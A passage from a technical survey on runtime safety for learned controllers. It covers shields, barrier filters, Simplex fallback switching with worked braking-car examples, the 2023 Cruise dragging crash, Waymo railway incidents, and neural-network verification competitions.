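Shields have the same weakness, which is easy to overlook because of how the game is set up. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the controller automatically wins if the environment does something the model rules out. The shield then no longer has to block anything, so engineers need a separate rule for this case. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a preset action such as braking or landing, or allowing only the safest available action. They also note that a shield cannot guarantee that a vision system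 classifies an object correctly.

Even a model based on data can underestimate risk. If an action never fails in 100 trials, its estimated risk is zero, but a true risk of about 3% would also fit the data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate a range for each probability and build the shield for the worst values in it. In simulations, shields built from single estimates often missed the required safety level when data were scarce. The robust shields met it, but agents using them earned less reward at first. In one version of Pacman, small samples made the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each safety measurement used only 15 test runs, so the results are weak evidence about rare failures.

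Some filters learn the model itself. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for one such filter in the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The unfiltered policy broke the limits on 23% of steps and the filtered policy on none, with almost identical reward. A policy trained with a penalty for violations still broke the limits on 22% of steps and had a lower average reward. Across the study's tasks, the accuracy of the learned model was the main predictor of how well the filter worked.

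A crude model can even make a good policy less safe. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) added a filter to policies that keep small drones apart when satellite navigation is unreliable. The filter used only the current distance and closing speed over a single step, while the policy had learned manoeuvres that took longer to work. When the filter weighted closing speed heavily, small errors in measured speed caused large changes in its limits, and the drones became less safe than with no filter. The policy had trained without the filter and had only a few actions to choose from, so a filter that allowed finer corrections might have done better.

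### Delay and weak brakes

The barrier condition assumes the filter can adjust the command continuously. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, warns that guarantees based on this assumption may not hold when commands come at intervals or arrive late.

The example car gets a new command every 0.1 s. Engineers might set α = 20 to reduce interference. When the car is 34 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, it has 0.67 m more than it needs to stop, and the filter requires braking of only 2 m/s². By the next command the car is 32.0 m away at 19.8 m/s and needs 32.7 m to stop. Even with full braking from then on, it hits the obstacle at about 2.8 m/s. In this example, α must not exceed roughly 10, which is one divided by the time between commands. Above that, the car can use up its whole margin within one cycle.

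A delay in the brakes has a similar effect. If they respond 0.2 s late, a car at the edge of its safe set travels 4 m too far and hits the obstacle at 6.9 m/s. Engineers can account for a delay τ by subtracting the distance covered during it, vτ, from h. At 50 m with α = 1 and τ = 0.2 s, this tightens the limit from −1 to about −2.1 m/s².

The function also has to account for the limits of the actuators. Suppose an engineer wants to keep the car at least 5 m from the obstacle and chooses h = d − 5. With α = 1, the condition becomes v ≤ d − 5, which a car at 20 m/s still satisfies at 25 m. To keep satisfying it, the car would have to brake at 20 m/s², more than three times what its brakes guarantee. This function is not a valid barrier, because no available command can keep the condition satisfied. The function used above meets this requirement, since at the edge of its safe region it requires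 braking at exactly 6 m/s².

### Constraints that conflict

When a filter enforces several limits at once, there may be no command that satisfies all of them. If the obstacle ahead requires braking of at least 4 m/s² and a car close behind allows at most 3 m/s², no command satisfies both. Many filters then relax one of the limits, with a large penalty in their calculation for violating it. The choice of which limit to relax should follow the ranking in the specification, because otherwise it depends on the weights a programmer chose.

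This happens easily in crowded spaces. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) tested a barrier filter on a simulated robot moving among 20 obstacles. The filter cut the share of runs with a collision from 19.4% to 10.8%, though in theory such filters should prevent them all. The study attributes the remaining collisions to constraints that conflict when actuator force is limited, and to commands that are sent at intervals rather than continuously.

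*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* reports both the violation rate and how often the filter has to relax its constraints. Reporting both helps because a system with few violations may have avoided harm partly by luck if its filter often relaxed the constraints.

### State spaces too large to solve

The number of states in a shield's game grows very quickly as cars are added. A grid with 200 distances and 60 speeds gives 12,000 states for one car. A second car with its own distance and speed raises the total to 144 million, and a third raises it to 1.7 trillion. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, so even this coarse model of three cars would be too large without simplification.

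Limits on acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) make the problem harder because the shield has to remember several past positions. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) solves the position and speed limits first and discards the losing states before considering the other limits. On a grid of 540 by 120 cells, this took 24 s, while two methods that solved everything together exceeded the 60 s time limit. When the car could move up to 16 cells per step instead of 12 and the motion limits were slightly looser, all three methods ran out of time. The faster method relies on discarding many states early, and in this case it could discard almost none.

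Engineers can also compute a shield during operation, only for the states the system might reach in the next few steps. In their survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) caution that one such method has no upper limit on its computing time. The method therefore suits systems that can pause until the computation finishes, unlike a car moving at 20 m/s.

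### Training with the shield on

Researchers disagree about whether a policy should learn with its shield already active. The main argument in favour is that the policy can then explore without causing damage, which is essential when it trains on a real machine. It may also learn faster because it does not waste time on crashes. Könighofer and colleagues simulated a drone while a second drone tried to collide with it. With a shield, the drone never crashed and reached a similar reward in a fraction of the training time it needed without one.

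Training with the filter also prepares the policy for having its commands changed. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a policy and a filter together, also tested a policy trained without the filter. That policy earned less reward because it had not adapted to the corrections, and it was slightly less safe.

A policy may come to rely on the shield during training. If the policy proposes an unsafe action, the shield substitutes a safe one, and the training program credits the reward to the original proposal, the policy has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe proposals can become part of the best policy under this scheme. A restrictive shield may also keep the policy from exploring situations that would help it generalise.

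One response is to penalise every proposal that the shield has to correct. This discourages unsafe proposals but is not guaranteed to eliminate them, and in one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, policies trained with the penalty settled on a worse route. Another response is to build the barrier condition into the reward. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) did this for simulated connected vehicles and measured how much a filter would have had to change the resulting commands. The required change was 1.3%, compared with 10.0% for a reward based on distance and 1.9% for one based on time to collision.

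The filter is still needed after such training. In the test with 20 obstacles, adding the barrier condition to the reward reduced the collision rate from 19.4% to 15.6%, while the filter alone reduced it to 10.8%. Using both reduced it only slightly further, to 9.8%.

The objection therefore matters most when the shield might be wrong or unavailable. A shield that works and stays on prevents unsafe proposals from causing harm, but if its model is wrong, a policy trained to rely on it may not avoid unsafe actions by itself. A sensible compromise is to train with the shield on, log every correction, and test the policy in simulation with the shield off. If that test reveals many unsafe proposals, developers can retrain the policy or repair the network in the regions where it fails, and keep the shield on to catch any that remain.

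## Handing control to a fallback

A shield or filter corrects commands one at a time and leaves the learned controller in charge. That may not be enough if the controller keeps producing unsafe commands, or if a software fault stops it from sending commands at all. The system can then hand control to a fallback, a simpler controller that engineers have analysed beforehand.

The standard design for handing control to a fallback is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s for conventional control software. An advanced controller normally runs the system while a trusted fallback stands by, and on every cycle a decision rule chooses between them. The rule must switch to the fallback while the system is still in the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can keep it safe.

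Running several copies of a learned controller gives weaker protection than adding a fallback that works differently. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that redundant components can share a design fault, a common problem with learned components. A fallback with a different design is less likely to fail at the same moment as the controller. Industrial plants apply the same principle with separate shutdown systems.

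Zheng and colleagues recommend Simplex for learned controllers because tests and proofs completed before release cannot cover everything the system will encounter. The standards body ASTM has an aviation standard for the method, F3269, in which a safety monitor disengages the "complex function" when it misbehaves and starts a "recovery function". Developers may use this arrangement alongside or instead of the usual design-time assurance.

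### The switching rule for the braking car

The car from the earlier examples travels at 20 m/s, can reliably brake at 6 m/s² and gets a new command every 0.1 s. It needs 33.3 m to stop, but a rule that switches to the fallback only when the obstacle is 33.3 m away can act too late. The learned controller might accelerate just before that point, and the next check comes 0.1 s later. The rule must therefore check whether the fallback could still stop the car in time after one more step of the worst command the learned controller can give.

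Suppose that command is an acceleration of 3 m/s². During the step, the car covers

20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.02 m

and reaches 20.3 m/s. Full braking then takes

20.3²/(2 × 6) = 34.34 m.

The fallback must take over if the obstacle is closer than the sum of the two, 36.4 m. Changing the assumptions changes this distance:

| Assumptions at 20 m/s | Takeover distance |
|---|---|
| Braking of 6 m/s², a check every 0.1 s | 36.4 m |
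| The same, but the brakes respond 0.2 s late while the car keeps accelerating | 42.5 m |
| The same as the first row, but a check every 0.5 s | 48.9 m |
| Braking of 3 m/s² on a wet road, a check every 0.1 s | 70.7 m |

The dry-road guarantee does not hold on the wet road in the last row. A car that still switches at 36.4 m there hits the obstacle at about 13.5 m/s, even though the rule and the fallback both work as designed. As with following distances, engineers must either use one cautious braking figure for all roads or estimate the available braking, and the estimate may be wrong.

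The rule can also use time instead of distance. In *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026), a certificate guarantees that the system will stay safe for at least a certain time, and the fallback takes over once that time is no longer than one sampling step. The safety proof assumes the switch is instant. For the example car, a delay of 0.2 s would add about 6 m to the takeover distance.

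*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) automates proofs of two properties that such a decision rule needs: it must check the system often enough, and the system must recover within a bounded time.

### Computing the recoverable set

A short formula gives the recoverable set for one car and one obstacle, but most systems need more computation. Engineers can compute a single set in advance, but it has to hold in the worst conditions, so the fallback takes over more often than necessary. Computing the set during operation can account for current conditions but may overload a small onboard computer.

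*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) combines the two approaches. Engineers measure beforehand how each fallback behaves, and the vehicle uses these measurements to build a recoverable set for its current situation. The design allows several fallbacks, and one can hand over to another. Across three runs, a fallback intervened three times, for at most 1.05 s, and the vehicle stayed within its limit of 1 m from the intended path. These runs show that the method can avoid needless interventions, but three are too few to provide much evidence about rare failures.

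Switching at the last possible moment gives the learned controller the most freedom, but the fallback may then have to make a violent manoeuvre. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) certifies only the recovery manoeuvre and optimises the time of the switch. It scores each candidate time on how recoverable the system is, how much switching improves on carrying on, and how abrupt the handover would be. The search excludes any time after the system has left the certified region, even if its current path would later re-enter it.

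### Handing control back

In the simplest version, the fallback keeps control until a person resets the system. This design is easy to verify because the system can switch only once, but a single false alarm ends the trip. In the earlier example, 1,000 cars had 18 bursts of false alarms an hour, and each burst could strand a car.

Returning control as soon as the takeover rule permits causes other problems. Suppose the example car is 36.3 m from the obstacle, so the fallback brakes. After one cycle the car has slowed to 19.4 m/s and is 34.33 m away. The takeover distance at that speed is 34.30 m, so the fallback returns control. If the learned controller accelerates again, it uses up almost the whole margin, and the fallback has to brake until the car stops about 3 cm from the obstacle. The car never breaks the safety rule, but passengers would find the ride unacceptable.

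The alternation can also go on indefinitely, for example if the learned controller follows the car in front at 40 m and the fallback requires 43 m. Rapid alternation wears out the brakes and can make a system unstable even if each controller would keep it stable alone.

Engineers usually prevent this by making the condition for return stricter than the condition for takeover. For example, the fallback might keep control for at least 2 s and return it only when the car has 20 m more than the takeover distance. The fallback then also keeps control longer after every false alarm.

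A stricter condition alone does not prove that the switching ends. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) gives a proof based on a number that measures how far the system is from its goal. The learned controller must reduce this number at every step it is allowed to take. A rejected step can raise it by a limited amount, and the fallback must more than make up for that increase before it returns control. If the number starts at 10 and each round of switching lowers it by at least 0.5, there can be at most 20 rounds. The proof holds only if the fallback can recover from every state in which the learned controller's step was rejected.

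*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) designs backup controllers that must return the system to its normal region by a deadline without leaving a larger safe region on the way. It prepares a different backup controller for each sampling period, so the system can save computing time by sampling less often when that is enough.

A 2026 proposal for spacecraft control instead gives the main controller a deadline to recover. A safeguard that switched permanently to a safe hold could suppress even a capable controller. The proposal sets the deadline using conformal calibration, the method described earlier for setting alarm thresholds. The safeguard gives the controller until then to adapt, and steps in if it has not recovered. This kept the controller 94.5% autonomous while still catching failures to recover. Waiting suits a system that can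 tolerate a period of poor control, but the example car has only 3.3 s before it must brake.

### Learning from the fallback, or doing without a verified one

When the fallback takes over, Neural Simplex retrains the learned controller on the situations in which it proposed unsafe commands, and later gives it back control. This has been tested on a ground rover crossing a field of obstacles and on an artificial pancreas. Retraining during operation doesn't affect the safety guarantee, because the guarantee comes from the fallback and the decision rule, which stay the same.

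*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Usama Mehmood and colleagues, 2022) presents a design in which neither controller has to be proven safe. The design resembles the predictive safety filter, except that the fallback proposes the escape plan and the decision rule only checks it against a model of the system. If the plan is safe, the rule accepts the advanced controller's command and stores the plan. If not, the system follows the last plan it stored.

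For the example car at 40 m, the fallback might propose full braking after one more step of acceleration. The car would then stop with 3.6 m to spare, so the check accepts the command. If the fallback mistakenly proposes coasting, the check rejects it and the car follows the earlier braking plan. Provided the model is right, a bad fallback therefore makes the car stop more often but cannot make it unsafe. In simulations with such a check, neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding. This approach requires a safe plan to start with and a check that finishes within every cycle.

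Barrier-based Simplex does more of the analysis in advance. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) uses a barrier function to prove that the fallback is safe, then derives the switching rule from the same function. The rule is based on how far the function could fall before the next check. In the car example, the function from the previous section is the distance left over after an emergency stop, and it can fall by at most 3.0 m in one step. The fallback therefore takes over when that distance is less than 3.0 m, which again happens 36.4 m from the obstacle.

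Damare and colleagues tested the method on a simulated microgrid (a small local power network) with a neural controller trained by reinforcement learning. The switching rule required little computation and kept the microgrid safe even when an attacker manipulated the neural controller. It did not switch much earlier than necessary.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets

The best field evidence for this kind of switching comes from the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that the US Air Force began installing in its F-16s in 2014 to protect human pilots. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

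Whether an aircraft is in this recoverable set depends on its orientation as well as its height. An aircraft diving at 45° and 200 m/s loses roughly 300 m of height in a 5 g pull-up. If it is upside down and takes a second to roll upright, it loses about 140 m before the pull-up begins, so it has to start recovering at a greater height.

The designers ranked doing no harm and not impeding the pilot above avoiding collisions. The system therefore waits to act until almost the last moment, when an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Pilots would probably have switched off a system that interrupted them during normal low flying.

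By 2021 the Air Force credited the system with saving about ten pilots. One of them, a student, lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona in 2016, and the F-16 dived faster than the speed of sound before the system pulled it out. These cases are strong evidence that a late automatic takeover can work in service. But a count of saves leaves out unnecessary pull-ups and crashes the system failed to prevent. The ground is also fixed and mapped, while a car's fallback has to deal with moving people and vehicles.

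### Choosing a safe state

An aircraft can fly on after pulling up, but a road vehicle's fallback usually ends in a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, often a stop, that the vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. According to InsideEVs, a Waymo car makes a controlled stop when it detects an abnormal force or a situation from which it cannot recover. Remote specialists then look at its sensor feeds and may suggest a route out. If the car stays blocked, Waymo may send a field team.

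Stopping is a poor choice for some machines. *Physical AI* gives the example of a legged robot that freezes mid-stride and falls over. Cutting the power can also make a robot drop a load. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026), a monitor instead switches a walking robot to a balancing policy when it predicts a fall or its prediction is very uncertain. Under the hardest pushes in simulation, the monitor predicted a fall with high confidence an average of 0.58 s before the robot's torso hit the ground. That may be enough time to soften the fall.

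Engineers can arrange several responses into what *Physical AI* calls a fallback ladder. A car might leave the freeway at the next exit, pull onto the shoulder or stop in its lane. Leaving the freeway requires working perception and steering, while stopping in the lane may need little more than the brakes. The car should use the best response that does not depend on whatever has failed. A fallback also protects only against the hazards engineers designed it for. For instance, load shedding disconnects customers when a power grid runs short of generation, but it can worsen a rise in voltage.

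The states a system can recover from depend on which responses are available. *RESCUE* (2026) examined 66 failed runs of a robot policy that takes images and language as input. By the study's criterion, 14 of the runs contained a moment from which the robot could still have recovered if the policy could only carry on. With a scripted recovery manoeuvre available, 33 did. Among the 14 runs, in those where the robot dropped an object, the last such moment typically came 34 steps before the drop, so a monitor triggered only by the drop would have been far too late.

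A fallback's success rate means little without the conditions in which engineers measured it. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes assessing a driverless car's "transferability", its ability to hand over to a fallback and reach a safe state before a fault becomes dangerous. This would replace asking whether a driver could control the car after a fault. Test reports would state the type of fault, the scene, the manoeuvre, and how long detection, handover and stopping took. They would also record where the car stopped, so a stop on a railway crossing would not count the same as a stop on the shoulder.

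### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 m) while pulling over. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the events from reports that Cruise commissioned. Times are in seconds relative to the car's impact with the pedestrian:

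| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk against the signal; the car is accelerating towards it at about 5.5 mph |
| −7.7 | The car predicts that the pedestrian will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | The pedestrian leaves the car's lane; the car is at about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic makes the pedestrian stop in the neighbouring lane |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in that lane hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
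| −2.0 | The Cruise car loses track of the pedestrian, and later recognises the person only intermittently |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead; braking now would prevent the collision |
| −0.25 | The car sends braking and steering commands at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph and wrongly registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
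| 1.78 | The car comes to a momentary stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging the pedestrian at up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because the pedestrian's body is resisting the car's movement |
| by 5 | Remote assistants connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode, and it gradually slows |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest with the pedestrian underneath |

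Before the impact, the car accelerated towards an occupied crosswalk because a machine-learning model predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time. The car's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were also consistent with a collision between the two, but its software did not account for that possibility.

The fallback caused the dragging. The car had stopped, but a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, because it treated the crash as a side impact, after which moving out of traffic can make sense. An error in its map also contributed. One of its cameras showed the pedestrian's lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. The pull-over might have continued for up to 100 feet if the wheel slip had not ended it.

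Koopman argues that a single minimal risk condition is inadequate in complex situations. Despite the term, the industry definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and other states may carry less risk. Koopman's main recommendation is that after a collision a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it. It should also wait briefly for remote assistance. The remote assistants connected about 3 s after the car began to pull over, so a short wait would have let them see the scene before the car moved.

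A car that stays put blocks traffic and may cause a second crash. Robotaxis had been criticised for such blockages, and Koopman suggests this pressure may have influenced the design. Still, a rule to stay put after hitting an unidentified object works even when the car fails to recognise a person, while pulling over is safe only if the car has correctly identified what happened. Staying put seems clearly better on a city street at low speed, but the better choice is less obvious on a freeway or beside a fire, and engineers need to work out exceptions to the rule beforehand.

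Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would stay stopped after a similar collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so Cruise had little chance to show that the change worked on the road.

### Stopping near railway tracks

The opposite rule, to keep moving, matters at railway crossings. On 7 March 2026 an empty Waymo car in Texas stopped between the crossing arm and the tracks as a train passed. According to BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing*, Waymo said the lights had just begun to flash and the car had calculated that braking before the arm risked a rear-end collision.

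Newswav's *Terrifying moment Waymo stops between railway tracks and stop arm* adds, from the company's analysis, that the car approached at 22 mph, began to slow about 13 m from the gate, and stopped more than 2.5 m before the tracks. Stopping within 13 m from that speed requires braking at about 3.7 m/s², which is firm but normally possible on a dry road. Where the car stopped therefore depended on how its software weighted the risk of a rear-end collision against the risk of standing close to a passing train.

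A car on rail tracks must not treat stopping there as its safe state. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove along light-rail tracks with a rail car not far behind, and its passenger jumped out (SlashGear, *Waymo Car Caught On Video Cruising Down Light Rail Tracks*).

On 17 November 2026 another driverless Waymo became stranded on trolley tracks in downtown San Diego. According to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, which draws on press coverage, the gates were down and the warning lights were flashing when the car reversed through a gate arm to clear the tracks. The arm was damaged, and there were no reports of a train hitting the car. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026), published by the public broadcaster KPBS, reports that local transportation officials called for more local control over autonomous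 vehicles after the trolley station incident and the state's ban on Waymo's freeway driving.

The Machine Record gives no cause, so it is unclear whether a learned model was at fault or a fallback had stopped the car there. Once the car was on the tracks, breaking the barrier arm was the right choice, since damaging it does much less harm than a collision with a train. A ranked specification should explicitly permit breaking the arm in that situation.

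US federal rules generally require railway crossings to give at least 20 s of warning before a train arrives. A car stopped on the tracks that accelerates at 1.5 m/s² can move 10 m in less than 4 s, but waiting 10 s for a remote assistant to answer would use up half of that minimum warning. The car must therefore be able to leave the tracks without waiting for advice. Better still, it should avoid stopping there by entering a crossing only if there is room to stop on the far side.

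## Proving properties of a neural policy

Monitors, shields and fallbacks deal with bad commands while a system runs. Engineers can also try to prove before release that a policy never gives a certain kind of bad command. They choose a region X of inputs and check whether the output π(x) has a stated property for every x in X. For the braking car, X might cover speeds from 20 to 25 m/s and gaps from 10 to 33 m, and the property might be that the policy brakes at 6 m/s² or more.

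Tests alone cannot settle this question, because X contains infinitely many inputs. A program called a verifier analyzes all of them at once. It proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input that breaks it), or runs out of time.

Many policy networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive (the neuron is "on") and 0 otherwise (it is "off"). For any fixed combination of on and off neurons, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a verifier can easily find its maximum. But 300 neurons allow up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, which is too many to try one by one.

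### Bounds on a two-neuron network

Verifiers avoid listing the combinations by computing bounds on the output. A tiny network shows how:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Let x1 lie in [0.4, 0.6] and x2 in [0.5, 0.7]. The property to prove is y ≤ 0.35.

The simplest method, interval bounds, carries a lowest and highest value through each operation:

- x1 − x2 lies in [−0.3, 0.1], so the first neuron outputs at most 0.1.
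- x2 − x1 lies in [−0.1, 0.3], so the second neuron outputs at most 0.3.
- Therefore y ≤ 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4.

This does not prove the property. Interval bounds treat the two neurons as unrelated, but the neurons are never on together, so no input gives 0.4.

Splitting the region into two cases fixes this:

- If x1 ≥ x2, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first at most 0.1, so y ≤ 0.1.
- If x1 ≤ x2, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 0.3, so y ≤ 0.3.

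Every input falls into one of these cases, so y ≤ 0.3, which proves the property.

Linear bounds are a tighter alternative to intervals. They enclose each neuron's output between two straight lines that depend on the input. Write z for x1 − x2, which lies between −0.3 and 0.1. Over this range each ReLU curve lies below the line that joins its end points:

ReLU(z) ≤ 0.25z + 0.075

ReLU(−z) ≤ −0.75z + 0.075

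Adding them gives y ≤ −0.5z + 0.15. The right-hand side is largest at z = −0.3, where it equals 0.3. Here the linear bounds prove the property without a split because they express both neurons in terms of the same z.

Linear bounds of this kind are not always tight enough. Over the same range, the output ReLU(z + 0.1) − 2·ReLU(z) never exceeds 0.1, but the best upper limit they give is 0.15. To prove a limit of 0.12, the verifier has to split the range at z = 0 and bound each part separately, which gives a limit of exactly 0.1.

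Leading verifiers combine the two techniques in a method called branch and bound, which Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) describe in *Closing the Loop*. The verifier first computes linear bounds for the whole input region. If these fail to prove the property, it splits the problem into parts, either by dividing the region or by considering the cases where a neuron is on and off separately, and computes new bounds for each part. It stops when it has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample. Graphics processors can work on many parts at once, but splitting every part in two for 20 rounds would produce about a million parts, so it is important to choose splits that tighten the bounds.

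### ACAS Xu

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace its very large lookup table, and Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties for them in 2017. One property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. It takes five measurements of the two aircraft as input and scores five possible turn advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, for a total of 186 checks. Originally, some checks never finished, and the rest took between seconds and days.

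They are now part of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools completed all 186 checks within the limit of 116 s per check. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, took about 2 s for many of them. The property held in 139 checks and failed in 47.

The properties concern one piece of advice at a time, so a failed check does not mean that two aircraft would collide. The network might give better advice a second later. A network that passed every check could also still steer one aircraft into another through a series of turns that are each permitted.

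### What verifiers could solve in 2026

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 sets of problems with 3,373 checks in total. The winning tool solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. The table shows its results on some of the sets:

| Problem set | Networks | Checks solved | Held | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 neurons each | 186 of 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | systems with 2 to 6 state variables | 12 of 12 | 6 | 6 |
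| Stability of a drone controller | small ReLU networks | 80 of 80 | 68 | 12 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers | 123 of 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Image classifiers chosen to be hard to verify | six convolutional networks | 38 of 60 | 27 | 11 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 36 of 45 | 0 | 36 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its checks change only a single pixel. No tool proved any property of the much smaller traffic-sign networks, and the winner found counterexamples for 80% of those properties.

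Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One early prototype made 955 of these errors, while the winner made one. Wrong proofs are harder to catch than wrong counterexamples, because anyone can run a counterexample through the network. For instance, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 vision-transformer properties held, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT may be better at transformers, but it made ten errors on other sets, and the transformer set contains few false properties that would expose a mistake. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues suggest requiring tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

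### Following the loop over time

To show that a policy keeps a system safe, engineers have to verify it together with the physics, which is called closed-loop verification. The usual method computes reachable sets:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible initial state.
2. Bound the commands that the policy can give anywhere in this set.
3. Use the physical model to bound every state that could follow, including the effect of disturbances.
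4. Repeat from the new set until the end of the chosen period.

If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that period. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the sets also contain states the system cannot reach.

These surplus states can multiply quickly. Suppose a lane-keeping policy halves the car's offset x from the lane centre at every step, so the correction is u = −0.5x and the next offset is x + u. If x starts between −1 and 1 m, the car is within 1 mm of the centre after ten steps. A verifier that uses only intervals puts u between −0.5 and 0.5 m and the next offset between −1.5 and 1.5 m, because it doesn't track that the policy always steers against the offset. After ten steps its interval extends to 58 m on either side.

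If the verifier keeps u as a linear function of x, it gets 0.5x for the next offset and the error disappears. With a real network and nonlinear physics, a linear function is only an approximation, so some error remains at each step and carries into the next. The shape used to represent the set also matters, because a square turned by 45° needs an upright box 1.41 times as wide to contain it. After ten such turns, with a new box drawn each time, the box is 32 times as wide as the original square.

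The annual ARCH-COMP competition has a category for these closed-loop problems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe results for four tools on 12 benchmark systems. One of the tools, CORA, proved 14 of 23 checks, refuted seven and left two undecided. Some of its results:

| System | State variables | Controller | Period covered | Result and computing time |
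|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s | proved in 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | proved in 33 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | proved in 412 s |
| The same robot, robust training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | proved in 2.3 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | undecided after 95 s |

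The robot's two controllers are the same size, but the one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points was about 180 times faster to verify. Training for verifiability can therefore help. In the docking problem, simulated flights looked stable, but the computed sets grew so much that CORA could not prove anything.

The benchmarks also include VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. In the benchmark, an aircraft descends towards another about 130 ft below, and the two must stay more than 100 ft apart vertically for ten seconds. Assuming the pilot always accelerates at the middle of the advised range, CORA proved that this separation holds for descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 ft/s and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5 ft/s. With the worst permitted acceleration, only the slowest descent was safe. The advice therefore has to be judged together with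 how pilots carry it out, which the ten ACAS Xu properties don't cover.

A closed-loop proof can also cover far fewer situations than its headline result suggests. In the cruise-control problem, both cars start at about 30 m/s, within ranges only 0.2 m/s wide, and the car in front then brakes with a command of 2 m/s². Covering every pair of speeds from 0 to 40 m/s with ranges of that width would take 40,000 proofs. At 3.2 s each, they would take about 36 hours of computing, which is practical. But they would still cover only one braking command and starting distances of 79 to 100 m, and covering more values of either, or of any other quantity, would multiply the number of proofs.

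Branch and bound can reduce the growth of the sets. CLIPPER, a tool built by Akinwande and colleagues, treats the policy and the physics over all time steps as one large network, so it can split the set of states at any step, not only at the start. On two problems, this made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller for the same number of pieces. On 12 checks from the 2025 competition, CLIPPER produced a result for ten and CORA for eight. CLIPPER verified the cruise-control system in 0.5 s, compared with 60 s for CORA. CORA was faster when the vehicle turned, because CLIPPER encloses states in upright boxes. These tests used discrete-time versions of the problems, so the times are not comparable with those in the table.

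### Certificates that avoid step-by-step calculation

A barrier certificate, the measure of danger B introduced earlier, can prove safety for unlimited time without computing a chain of reachable sets. When chance plays no part, B has to meet three conditions:

B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state

B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state

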